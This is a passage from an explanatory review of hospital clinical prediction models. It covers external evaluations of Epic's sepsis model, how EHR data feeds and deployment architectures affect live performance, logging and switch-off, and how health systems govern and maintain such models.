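Cull and colleagues reported better results in 2023, with an AUROC of 0.83 and 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after their health system introduced an alert based on the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study at high risk of bias because it compared periods before and after the alert and found its sepsis patients through billing codes. An alert can make staff look harder for sepsis and record milder cases. If 200 of 1,000 recorded patients die, and the hospital then also records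 500 patients with milder cases, 10 of whom die, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even if the alert saves no one.

### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicions

Kamran and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether the model warned doctors about anything they didn't already suspect. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10 a.m. and orders antibiotics. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raises the score. At 11 a.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would count this as a correct prediction, although the doctor had already acted.

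The researchers evaluated the model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, to separate useful warnings from late ones. Each time, they used the model's highest score from a different part of the stay. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
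|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all hospitalizations that involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave a doctor almost no new information. This matters for most cases, because signs of treatment came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that the team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

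The AUROC of 0.47 depends partly on counting lactate tests as a sign of treatment. They were the first sign in 47% of the sepsis cases, and doctors may order them before they firmly suspect sepsis. When only antibiotics and fluids were counted, the AUROC was 0.55, still close to chance. The patients also overlap with those in the 2021 study, so the two Michigan papers are not independent evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

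With access to the formula, a hospital could have seen that antibiotics were an input and asked when they entered the score. It would still have needed its own data to find out how much of the model's accuracy came from them.

### The redesigned model

All of these results concern the first version. In June 2022 Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had released an update in autumn 2021, and that hospitals using it were seeing timelier alerts and fewer false positives (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). Dutta and colleagues date version 2 to November 2022, so Epic may have been describing an early release.

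Version 2 is a different kind of model, which combines the results of many small decision trees. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a suspected infection and failing organs. A hospital can also train the model on its own patients. When Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts did this, the result was part vendor model and part home-built. Epic fixed the structure, inputs and training settings, while the hospital's analysts matched each input to a local field and trained the model on about 250,000 of the hospital's encounters.

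Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally trained copies of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites, they used the score cutoff at each one that flagged 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that flags 60% of cases | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable early score |
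|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site. But the first version's best AUROC was slightly above Epic's original range, so the AUROC of 0.63 from Michigan depended on the patients and on how the researchers defined sepsis.

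The thresholds vary widely even though each site had trained the model on its own data. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases (last column of the table). Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Many of these patients were presumably so ill on arrival that doctors would have noticed them without the model, but a hospital that expects the model to cover its emergency department should know about the gap.

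Another weakness is that version 2 was already sending alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts may have caused some of the flagged patients to meet the definition. A large effect is less likely because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch and all four systems had already used alerts from the first version.

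Mass General Brigham avoided the problem with a silent run. Dutta and colleagues followed 198,494 encounters in 2024 and found an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. They report that the vendor, Epic, gave an AUROC range of 0.84 to 0.88 for version 2. At 60% sensitivity, they found a PPV of 20%, which matched the top of Epic's PPV range.

The AUROC of 0.89 comes from a population in which 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Patients with problems such as a sprained ankle are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of those involved sepsis.

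The researchers also repeated Kamran's test. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores that came after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but excluding those that came after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. Their conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade seems generous. Still, 0.75 is far above the first version's 0.47, so the redesign appears to have fixed much of the problem.

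Local training may not be the only reason version 2 performs well. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently ran the standard version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals without local training and still got an AUROC of 0.86 over 31,951 hospitalizations. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test the untrained model because all four of their sites had trained it. None of these evaluations directly compares the trained and untrained versions on the same patients, so a hospital can't tell from them how much local training would improve the model.

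Tuttle and colleagues also judged the model on its repeated scores through the stay. At each hour, they took a patient's highest recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Measured this way, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the PPV at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC then fell to 0.53, because an early false alert could mute a later, correct one.

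The other two teams got much higher AUROCs when they counted each score separately, at 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours at the four health systems and 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham. This may be partly because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. Most sepsis begins soon after patients arrive, so their method removes the easy contrast between new patients and those who have been stable for days.

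None of these three evaluations measured whether version 2 saves lives. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, nearly three years after version 2 came out.

### Vendors' own tests and the missing comparison

For version 2, Epic's figures and the outside ones largely agree. They also roughly agree for the company's model for unplanned readmissions, for which the meta-analysis gives a pooled AUROC of 0.70 and Epic gives 0.73. So the sepsis case is poor evidence that vendors routinely inflate their results. It is much better evidence that a vendor can accurately report how well a model predicts the wrong outcome. An AUROC of 0.83 for sepsis that doctors have already recognised and billed for is of little use to a nurse who wants an earlier warning.

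A hospital could have discovered this in 2018 by asking how Epic defined sepsis and when it started timing. But it could not have used the answers to choose a threshold or predict how many alerts its nurses would get each shift. Even the more trustworthy figures for version 2 are not enough for that, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

Wong, Currey and colleagues note that reported accuracy has generally been higher for other sepsis models, some of them from university teams, than for version 2. But those results come from different patients, often with different definitions of sepsis, so they don't show that hospitals should build their own models instead. Dutta and colleagues add that two such models, from Emory University and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, had results only from past data. The first Epic model also looked good on past data.

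The published record probably also overrepresents failures of vendor models compared with failures of home-built ones. Hundreds of hospitals ran the Epic model, so any of them with a capable research team could test it, and a poor result was newsworthy enough for a leading medical journal to publish. A home-built model may run at a single hospital, where the only people able to evaluate it are colleagues of the people who built it. If it fails, the hospital can switch it off without having to explain why to anyone outside.

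## How patient data reach the model and scores reach clinicians

A hospital can build a model and have someone else run it. Virtua Health, a health system in New Jersey, built its own model to predict when patients will go home and runs it in Epic's cloud (Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues, 2024, *Development and validation of a machine learning model*). Where a model runs affects who can stop it and whether anyone can later work out why a patient got a particular score.

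### From stored records to a score on the screen

A developer needs years of old records to train a model, and searching that much data in the live database could slow down the software clinicians use. Developers therefore usually train on a copy. Staff enter data into the EHR's live, or transactional, database. Each night a program extracts data from it, reorganises them and loads them into an analytic database, which is better suited to reports and research. Epic calls its live database Chronicles and the copy Clarity. Many academic centres make a further copy for researchers, often without patients' names.

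Once a model is in use, it needs current patient data. A sepsis model has to get them from the transactional database, or from messages that other hospital systems send as events happen. A model that estimates risk over the next two years can use the previous night's copy of the database.

The model calculates the score either in the EHR vendor's environment or on a separate server or cloud account. The vendor's environment means either the hospital's own installation of the EHR or the vendor's cloud.

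Data travel between these systems through interfaces. HL7 (Health Level Seven) messages are structured notices that one system sends another when, for example, a patient moves to another ward or the laboratory finishes a test. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a newer standard that lets a program request a particular item, such as a patient's latest potassium result, in a common format. Poddar and colleagues note that a US federal rule required FHIR interfaces to be available from the end of 2022. EHR vendors also have their own interfaces, which may give access to more of the record but work only with the vendor's own software.

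The score can then reach staff as a column in a list of patients, which they see only when they open the list, or as an alert that interrupts their work. It can also go out as a text message or appear in a separate app. Poddar and colleagues describe two models, one of which paged the patient's nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and paged again if the risk stayed high. The page included a warning that the patient was at risk but not the score, so staff couldn't tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

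### What the academic centres used

Kashyap and colleagues asked about each of these links in their 2020 interviews. Sites could use more than one option, so the numbers overlap.

| Link | What the sites used | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A research copy of the record | 13 of 20 |
| | The analytic database | 9 of 20 |
| | Other sources, such as saved streams of live data | 4 of 20 |
| Live data | The analytic database | 8 of 20 |
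| | Data from outside the EHR, including from patients' homes | 3 of 14 |
| Computer | The EHR vendor's environment, for the vendor's models | 12 of 20 |
| | A custom environment outside the EHR, for home-built models | 8 of 20 |
| Display | Inside the EHR | 11 of 14 |
| | Outside the EHR | 5 of 14 |

Rows with a denominator of 14 count only the sites with live models. The paper reports the 12 sites with vendor models as 60%, but they were 86% of the sites with live models. At least two sites showed scores both inside and outside the EHR. One sent messages to the phones of doctors in outpatient centres, and another had a web page that a triage nurse could use on a tablet while moving around the emergency department.

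The paper's abstract reports nine sites with set-ups other than the vendor's standard one, but its text describes the varied set-ups of ten sites with home-built models. The paper doesn't explain the figure of nine. Ten matches the paper's table, in which 12 sites had live vendor models, ten had live home-built models and eight had both.

The other inconsistency, which matters more for oversight, is about the most common source of live data for home-built models. It is given as the transactional database in the results but as the analytic database in the discussion. The paper doesn't include a count for the transactional database that would show which is correct. A hospital that scores patients from a nightly copy of its data can't warn anyone about what has happened since the last copy was made.

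National data on where models run are more limited. The 2025 AHA IT survey suggests that about one in six hospitals with models ran all of them outside the EHR.

### Running a model in the EHR vendor's environment

At the sites Kashyap and colleagues studied, a vendor's model usually arrived already trained. It took its inputs from the transactional database, ran in the hospital's EHR installation or the vendor's cloud, and showed its score in the EHR. The hospital had to build few connections because one company supplied nearly every part of the system.

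Hospitals can also import their own models into this environment. Kashyap and colleagues found that sites commonly did this with Predictive Model Markup Language, a file format that describes a model's inputs and weights so that a different program can run it. Someone still has to match each input in the file, such as "systolic blood pressure", to the right field in the live record.

At Virtua, for example, developers used 69,692 past admissions from the analytic database to train a model that predicts discharge dates. They tested it in a separate Epic environment, moved it to Epic's cloud and built a report that collects the model's inputs from the transactional database. Every hour, a job sends these inputs to the cloud and writes the results back into the EHR. The predicted date then appears next to the clinicians' own estimate in the list that staff go through on their rounds.

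The model makes one prediction per patient, after 18 hours in hospital, and doesn't update it. This supports early planning, but a value missing at that hour can distort the prediction for the rest of the stay. A deterioration model that runs every 15 minutes would correct its prediction at the next run after the value arrived.

### Running a model in a separate service

Stanford built a service for models written by its researchers, which Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe in *DEPLOYR*. They argue that vendors' platforms need less maintenance but make it hard to use a model trained on a hospital's own research data. Virtua managed to use its own training data on a vendor's platform, but the data came from Epic's standard analytic database, which is closer to the live record than a research copy is.

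Stanford's service works like this when a doctor orders a blood test:

1. The doctor signs the order, which triggers a rule in the EHR. The rule sends the patient's identifier to a small program in the hospital's own cloud account.
2. The program requests the patient's diagnoses, medicines and earlier results from the transactional database, through FHIR and Epic's own interfaces.
3. It translates these data into the names and categories of the research database where the developers trained the model, and calculates the score.
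4. It returns the score to the EHR, as an alert, a message or a column in a patient list, and saves a copy with the inputs and the time.
5. Another program later looks up what happened, for example whether the test result was abnormal, and adds it to the saved copy. A dashboard uses these pairs to track the model's accuracy.

The service can also run on a timer, such as every 15 minutes for all patients on a ward. It then has to get the ward's patient list from the EHR, so any patient missing from the list by mistake would not get a score.

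Computing cost less than $300 for a trial of 12 models that lasted about five weeks. The staff cost far more. A hospital needs engineers to connect the data, data scientists to check the models, EHR specialists to repair the connections after software upgrades, and network and security staff. Security review can also take longer than the programming. According to the review *Bridging the Gap*, cybersecurity approval caused the longest delay when the University of Wisconsin built a cloud service that screens clinical notes for opioid misuse. A lack of security clearance also significantly delayed a launch by Poddar and colleagues.

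Stanford later used the same framework for a model that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*). Nurses and other support staff usually ordered the test, the researchers learned, so an alert at that moment would have missed the specialist whose decision it was meant to inform. The researchers emailed the specialists instead. An EHR update during the study also changed the names of some medicines, which made it harder to match live data to the training data.

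*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and much larger design running in Philadelphia. The model used 550 inputs and silently scored every child in intensive care every 30 minutes. It detected 73% of 99 serious deteriorations between one and 24 hours ahead. A version with only 12 inputs detected 69%, a difference well within the margin of error. The smaller versions had been clearly less accurate in an earlier study on past data, so the larger model may still be better. But someone has to map each input correctly and keep it working, so a hospital with two engineers might reasonably prefer the 12-input version.

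Amsterdam UMC has combined a separate service with the vendor's environment. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates the two-year risk of death or an unplanned cardiac admission. At six each morning, a program identifies that day's cardiology outpatients. Their data pass from Epic's live database to its analytic copy, then to a data warehouse and a computing cluster that the hospital runs. The score returns through Epic's framework for predictive models to a column in the clinic's schedule, though only researchers can see it for now.

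Amsterdam's live data therefore take largely the same route as its training data, and the same code prepares both, which removes many ways the two could differ. However, the live data may be hours old. That delay hardly matters when predicting a patient's risk over two years, but it would make the design useless for predicting sepsis.

### A laboratory result that arrives too late

Suppose a hospital has a deterioration model that adds 3 points to a patient's score for each extra unit of lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood of very sick patients. The alert threshold is 65. At 1:40 p.m. a nurse draws blood from a woman with a kidney infection. The model runs at 2:00, before the laboratory files the result at 2:20.

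| | Analytic database, searched months later | Transactional database at 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Latest lactate | 4.2, dated 1:40 p.m. | 1.2, from that morning |
| Score at 2 p.m. | 68 | 59 |
| Alert | Yes | No |

The analytic database lists the lactate result under the time the nurse drew the blood. A developer who queries it for all data up to 2 p.m. gets the lactate of 4.2, calculates a score of 68 and counts a correct early warning. On the ward at 2 p.m., however, the score was 59 and nobody got an alert. The alert arrives at 2:30 if the model runs every 15 minutes, but may not arrive until the next afternoon if it runs once a day.

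The delay makes the test on past data too optimistic. It also affects the formula, which gives lactate a lot of weight because an up-to-date value was always available during training. With realistic gaps in the training data, the formula might have given more weight to breathing rate, which nurses record at the bedside. The delay can also make the live score too high, as when the morning's lactate was high and the new one is normal but the laboratory has not yet filed it.

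A developer can avoid much of this by using the time each value entered the record. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, based on their work at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Vital signs there often have one timestamp for the measurement and another for its entry into the EHR, and only the second shows when a model could have used the value.

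The time of entry doesn't help if staff or software later change the value. At the University of Michigan, Ötles and colleagues found that the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result, and that the start and end dates of medicines changed as treatment plans did. The researchers replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel or change, with records of the doses patients received, which arrive later but are more stable. They also argue that hospitals need a way to see the database as it was at any past moment.

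Sometimes the data aren't available in time. Poddar and colleagues' model, which predicts whether a patient with chronic bowel inflammation will need surgery, uses the medicines prescribed during the current visit as an input. The hospital's data warehouse didn't have them yet, so clinicians typed them into a form. The team recommends first working out what clinicians need to know and when, then looking for each input in the hospital's systems. A team that starts from a finished model can easily find out too late that one of its best predictors doesn't arrive until the next day.

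### How much accuracy the live data cost

After a year of silent scoring, the Michigan team tested the effect of the data source by extracting the same year's data again from the research database and running the same model on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.783 with the research data and 0.767 with the live data, a difference of 0.016, which is small enough to be chance. The AUROC on research data had been 0.778 the year before, so the new year's patients were no harder to rank.

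The Brier score, by contrast, worsened mostly between the two years, from 0.163 to 0.186 on research data, and only from 0.186 to 0.189 with the switch to live data. Fixing the data feed at Michigan would have done little to improve the predicted risks, which would have needed recalibration.

Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and research data at least once, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. Most of the differences had little effect on the model's performance. When the researchers replaced only the medication histories in the first months of live data with the research version, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. No other group of inputs raised it by more than 0.005. A hospital that finds thousands of small mismatches can start with the few groups of inputs that affect performance most.

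AUROC fell more at Stanford, where 12 models predicted whether blood tests would give abnormal results. All 12 did worse on live data than on past data. Their average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.74, and the sodium model's fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Drift may explain part of the loss, because the past data ended in 2021 and the trial took place in early 2023. The Michigan team had separated drift from missing inputs and faulty translation by extracting the data twice, but Corbin and colleagues could not do so for the Stanford models.

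At Virtua, the discharge model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 53% in testing and 44% in use. Mahyoub and colleagues suspect differences between the offline and live data, among other causes. The score stayed around 44% for the 16 months they studied. Drift would more likely have caused a gradual decline, so a mismatch present from the first day seems the better explanation. Staff may also have changed how they discharge patients once they could see the predictions.

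Some models lose little or no performance on live data. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.77 on live data and 0.76 on past data. But they had planned for only 100 live cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.87, so they could have missed a loss as large as the average in the earlier Stanford trial. The Philadelphia model detected 80% of deteriorations in data from 2021 and 2022 and 73% in live data. The interval around the live figure runs from 64% to 81%, so the model may have lost nothing or a substantial amount.

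### Tracing, undoing and stopping

Kashyap and colleagues did not report what sites logged or who could stop a model. The table below is inferred from how the published designs work, and a contract or local policy can change any of it.

| | Vendor's model in the vendor's environment | Home-built model in the vendor's environment | Home-built model in a separate service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the logs hold | Scores in the EHR, and whatever else the vendor stores | Scores in the EHR, plus the hospital's own model files | Whatever the team chose to save |
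| Who can restore an earlier version | The vendor, or the hospital if the vendor still offers the old version | The hospital's modelling team, with the vendor's tools | The team that runs the service |
| Who learns first of a broken feed | EHR staff or the vendor if the job fails outright, otherwise perhaps clinicians | EHR staff if the job fails, or the modelling team if it checks the inputs | The service's engineers, if they monitor it |
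| Who can switch the model off | The hospital's EHR staff, or the vendor if it hosts the model | The hospital's EHR staff | The engineers can stop the service, and EHR staff can remove the display |

The separate service gives a hospital the most control, but only if the team built the logs and somebody looks at them.

Logs matter most when someone wants to know why a patient got no alert. A reviewer who opens the record of the woman with the kidney infection the next day finds a lactate of 4.2 timestamped 1:40 p.m. and a score of 59 at 2:00, so the formula seems to have ignored a dangerous result. A log of the inputs would show that the program had used the morning's value. Stanford's service saves the inputs with each score for this kind of check. The design in *FHIR-Former* saves each score as a standard FHIR record, which provides an audit trail of predictions, but a score without its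 inputs wouldn't explain the missing alert. A useful log would also include the model's version, the threshold, and whether anyone saw the alert.

To restore an earlier version of a model, the team needs its formula, its threshold and the code that prepared its inputs. The Toronto hospital registers each component of a model with a version number, and Amsterdam keeps its scoring service in Git, a system that records every change to a program's code. Restoring an earlier version doesn't fix a problem caused by a change in the EHR. When the update at Stanford renamed medicines, an older version of the model would also have looked for the old names. Someone has to fix such a problem by correcting the translation between the EHR's names and the model's inputs.

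A complete feed failure is easier to notice than a partial one. Michigan's model produced no scores on 10 of 356 days because of a fault in the admission, transfer and discharge feed, which the researchers did not control. Of the 46 hospital stays where live and research scores differed most, 41 included many days when the model had not run.

When a request fails, Philadelphia's service uses the most recent data it has stored. This is sensible for a fault of a few minutes, but if the fault lasts all night, staff could see new scores based on old data. A service that works this way should display the age of the data or stop scoring after a set time.

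Poddar and colleagues had their program log the counts and averages of important inputs, and they make the machine-learning engineer responsible for watching for lost connections. Checking inputs usually finds problems sooner than waiting for accuracy to fall, because accuracy can't be measured until outcomes are known, which took from hours to weeks for the four models that Kopanitsa followed. But Toronto's nightly comparison of inputs with the training data covers the previous month, so if a field went empty yesterday, only about a thirtieth of its values would be missing. A simple count of yesterday's missing values would catch the problem much sooner than a statistical test for drift.

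Switching a model off can mean stopping the calculation or removing the score from the screen. If engineers stop only the calculation, the last scores may stay in the patient list, where a doctor could mistake yesterday's low risk for today's. Old scores would be especially hard to notice at Virtua, where predictions don't change during a stay even when the model is working. If EHR staff remove only the display, the model keeps running, which helps the team find the fault. When the model runs as a separate service, different departments may handle the two steps. A nurse who reports a faulty alert at night will probably reach the EHR help desk, which can act only if it knows that the alert comes from a model and has permission to turn it off.

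## Who chooses, approves and maintains the models

How a hospital organises its work on models determines who can permit the help desk to switch off a faulty alert and who then repairs the fault. Kashyap and colleagues sorted the 20 academic centres they studied into three types, mainly by who noticed the need for a model, who built it and who installed it.

### Researchers, IT departments and AI teams

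At ten sites, separate research groups built models and worked with the IT department to bring them into clinical use. These models usually began with a researcher's idea rather than a request from the hospital. At one institution, a faculty project to predict sepsis was moving to the wards with help from IT and operations staff.

At two sites, the IT department got and installed models from the EHR vendor or another company, while committees of frontline staff, subject experts and evaluation specialists oversaw the work. The other eight sites had or were setting up a dedicated AI team of engineers, clinicians and managers that could build or buy models.

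| | Research groups (10 sites) | IT department (2 sites) | AI team (8 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spots the need | Researchers, case by case | Committees, guided partly by what vendors offer | Staff across the organisation, through calls for proposals and a ticket system |
| Who builds | Clinicians and research groups | The EHR vendor or another company | The team's own researchers, or a vendor |
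| Who installs | IT department | IT department | AI team and IT department |
| Who maintains | IT department and the researchers | IT department and the vendor | AI team |

The paper has the least detail on maintenance. The entry for the two IT-led sites is inferred from who supplied and installed their models.

A model can stop receiving lactate results when the laboratory changes the code for the test. If a research group built the model, IT staff can see that the field is empty, but they may need the researcher to explain how the formula treats a missing value. If the researcher has moved to another university, IT staff may have to switch the model off. If the hospital bought the model, its IT department can call the vendor, whose engineers know the formula but not the hospital's laboratory. An in-house AI team understands both, but the hospital has to keep funding it.

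### Which models last

Kashyap and colleagues suggest that models from separate research groups may be more likely to be rejected or abandoned if long-term support is hard to organise. They expect models under an IT department to last longer, but they also expect fewer new ones. They think an AI team makes long-term maintenance more likely.

These are judgements from interviews. The researchers did not report how many models each site had launched or how long any of them had run. Six of the 20 sites had no live models to abandon. Only two sites were IT-led, and some of the AI teams were not yet fully in place.

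Other evidence gives the first claim some support. Poddar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% or less of the data science tools in the medical literature have reached clinical use. They attribute this partly to the engineering needed to make a research model run reliably in real time, which many software companies have permanent teams to do. But the estimate doesn't measure how long the tools that reached clinical use lasted.

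The second claim is plausible, but long use of a model is not always a good sign. Many organisations kept the first Epic sepsis model for years after its replacement came out, and a purchased model can keep running because nobody has decided to stop it.

The third claim looks weaker. Rojas, Rohweder and colleagues (2022) surveyed 25 health systems in *Predictive Analytics Programs at Large Healthcare Systems in the USA*. Sixteen had a team or individual responsible for clinical prediction models. All 16 helped deploy models, but only ten checked the safety and accuracy of models already in use. Some of the other six may have left this to another department. Still, a hospital can clearly have a central team without making it responsible for maintenance.

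A proper test would follow every model that a group of hospitals launched in the same year. After three years, researchers would record whether each model was still running, whether anyone had checked it and, if it had stopped, why. The reasons matter because replacing a model with a better one is good maintenance, but a simple count would include the old model among those that didn't last.

The number of launches matters too. If research groups launch 20 models and eight survive, while an IT department launches five and four survive, the research groups have a lower survival rate (40% against 80%) but have given the hospital twice as many lasting models.

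### How academic centres make decisions

Nong, Hamasha and colleagues interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023 to learn how centres decide which models to use (*How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools*, 2024). They found three approaches (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review, *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, 2024). Centres with "well-defined" governance had explicit, thorough procedures for reviewing models. Those with "emerging" governance were adapting procedures they already had for the EHR or other decision-support software. In the "interpersonal" approach, one person decided, without consistent requirements for evaluation.

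A hospital can combine any of these with any of Kashyap's types. A large AI team, for example, may need the approval of a single executive who follows no written procedure. That executive may know the models well and decide faster than a committee. But when the executive leaves, the hospital may have no record of why it approved a model or what would have justified stopping it.

According to a companion study from the same interviews, *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), the researchers started with 246 health systems, drew ten at random from each of four US regions, and added centres that informatics experts recommended for their use of advanced tools. This is a better starting point than Kashyap's search for health systems that publicise their models. Only 13 centres took part, so the study can show that the three approaches exist but not how common each is.

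The interviewers asked about equity last, to see who would raise the subject unprompted. People from nine of the 13 centres mentioned concerns about equity or bias, but only four centres treated them as a priority in governing models. Those four generally did so because of one person's interest or dedication.

Most participants thought of bias as a property of the model, such as unequal accuracy across racial groups. One participant described a different problem with a model that predicts missed appointments. The patients it flagged included people who needed a wheelchair or had no transport. If the clinic double-booked their slots and they did come, they would face a long wait, and they were the patients least able to cope with one. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the harm comes from the double-booking. A committee therefore has to ask both whether a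 score is right and what staff will do with it.

Staff time limited what most of these centres could do. One participant's evaluation group consisted of the participant, a faculty member and about half of a statistician's time. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review, likewise links the three approaches to each institution's resources. Nong and colleagues also found that EHR vendors significantly influenced how centres governed their models.

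### What approval looks like

CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, uses a single committee to review proposed uses of AI. Its 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other areas, and they have rejected 17 proposals, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Judging how strict the committee is would also require knowing how many proposals it approved.

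Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee. This gives oversight of AI to people who already have authority over the hospitals' work. But when a model affects more than one area, such as safety and billing, each committee may expect the other to deal with it.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that a central group at Bryan Health first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five specialist groups, covering areas such as clinical care, security and law, assess it with 12 questions each, or 60 in total. Bryan Health was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after launch.

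A committee that meets once a month can't look after a model day to day. Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have a business owner, who understands the clinical work it affects, and a technology owner, who understands the tool. A separate governance team should oversee both, with as little overlap in membership as possible. A purchased model still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give the role to someone in IT.

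Joyce and colleagues write that clear accountability for individual tools is "often lacking in practice". They base this on a workshop and interviews, so they can't say how common the problem is.

### What large health systems reported

The Scottsdale Institute, a non-profit, IT-focused network of health systems, has taken part in three surveys of its members. Rojas and colleagues ran the first in spring 2021. Guleria, Guptill and colleagues repeated some of its questions in 2023 (*Artificial intelligence integration in healthcare*, 2024). In autumn 2024, Poon, Lemak and colleagues asked about 37 uses of AI, including generative AI, but asked little about governance (*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 2025).

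| | Rojas and colleagues, 2021 | Guleria and colleagues, 2023 | Poon and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 25 of 42 non-academic members | 32 of 65 members | 43 of 67 members |
| Use of models | Sepsis and readmission models were the most common | 84% used predictive models in care | 67% had deployed sepsis models, 56% deterioration models and 52% readmission models, at least in limited areas |
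| Dedicated team | 64% (a team or an individual) | 53% | not reported |
| Dedicated budget | 24% | 30% | not reported |

The fall from 64% to 53% is not evidence that health systems were disbanding their teams, because the difference was not statistically significant and the first survey left out academic members. In 2023, 27 systems used predictive models but only 17 had a team, so at least 10 used models without one.

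Rojas and colleagues found a dedicated budget at only six of 25 systems in 2021, and Guleria and colleagues found one at eight of 27 in 2023. In comparing the two years, Guleria and colleagues mistakenly give the shares without a budget, 76% and 70%, as the shares with one. A team without its own budget may have to compete with other projects for the staff time it needs to keep checking old models.

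Of the 16 teams in the 2021 survey, 12 had fewer than nine members and 11 had existed for five years or less. Nine teams included a physician, and five included a nurse. By 2023, experts in clinical operations and quality improvement were more common on the teams, but the teams' duties had changed little.

In Poon's survey, 38% of the health systems working on clinical risk models reported a high degree of success with them. These ratings are the opinions of executives, many of whom helped choose the models. Of the respondents, 74% said they always tracked how much staff used their AI tools, though heavy use doesn't show that patients did better, and 17% said they always measured effects on health disparities.

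Most of these systems are large and interested in technology. Rojas and colleagues thought their own figures were probably the most optimistic estimates of how well health systems manage predictive models.

### Who is accountable for evaluation

The 2024 AHA IT survey asked hospitals with predictive models who was accountable for evaluating them. Respondents could tick more than one answer.

| Accountable for evaluating models | Share of hospitals |
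|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive models | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A decision-support committee or another general committee | 56% |
| A senior executive, such as the chief information officer | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| More than one of these | 74% |
| None of these | 3% |

The average hospital ticked nearly three of the five boxes, and 13% ticked all five, compared with about 5% if the answers had been unrelated. Some hospitals may have built several layers of review, or some respondents may have ticked every box that sounded right.

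Several layers of oversight can be a strength. Banks often divide control of their financial models into three "lines of defence". The unit that uses a model watches it, a separate risk team reviews it, and internal auditors check that the other two are doing their jobs. In a hospital, a department head might notice that a sepsis alert has stopped firing, and a committee might catch a decline in performance too slow for anyone on the ward to notice. But the AHA's list has no obvious equivalent of the auditor, so a hospital could tick all five boxes and still have nobody checking whether the others act.

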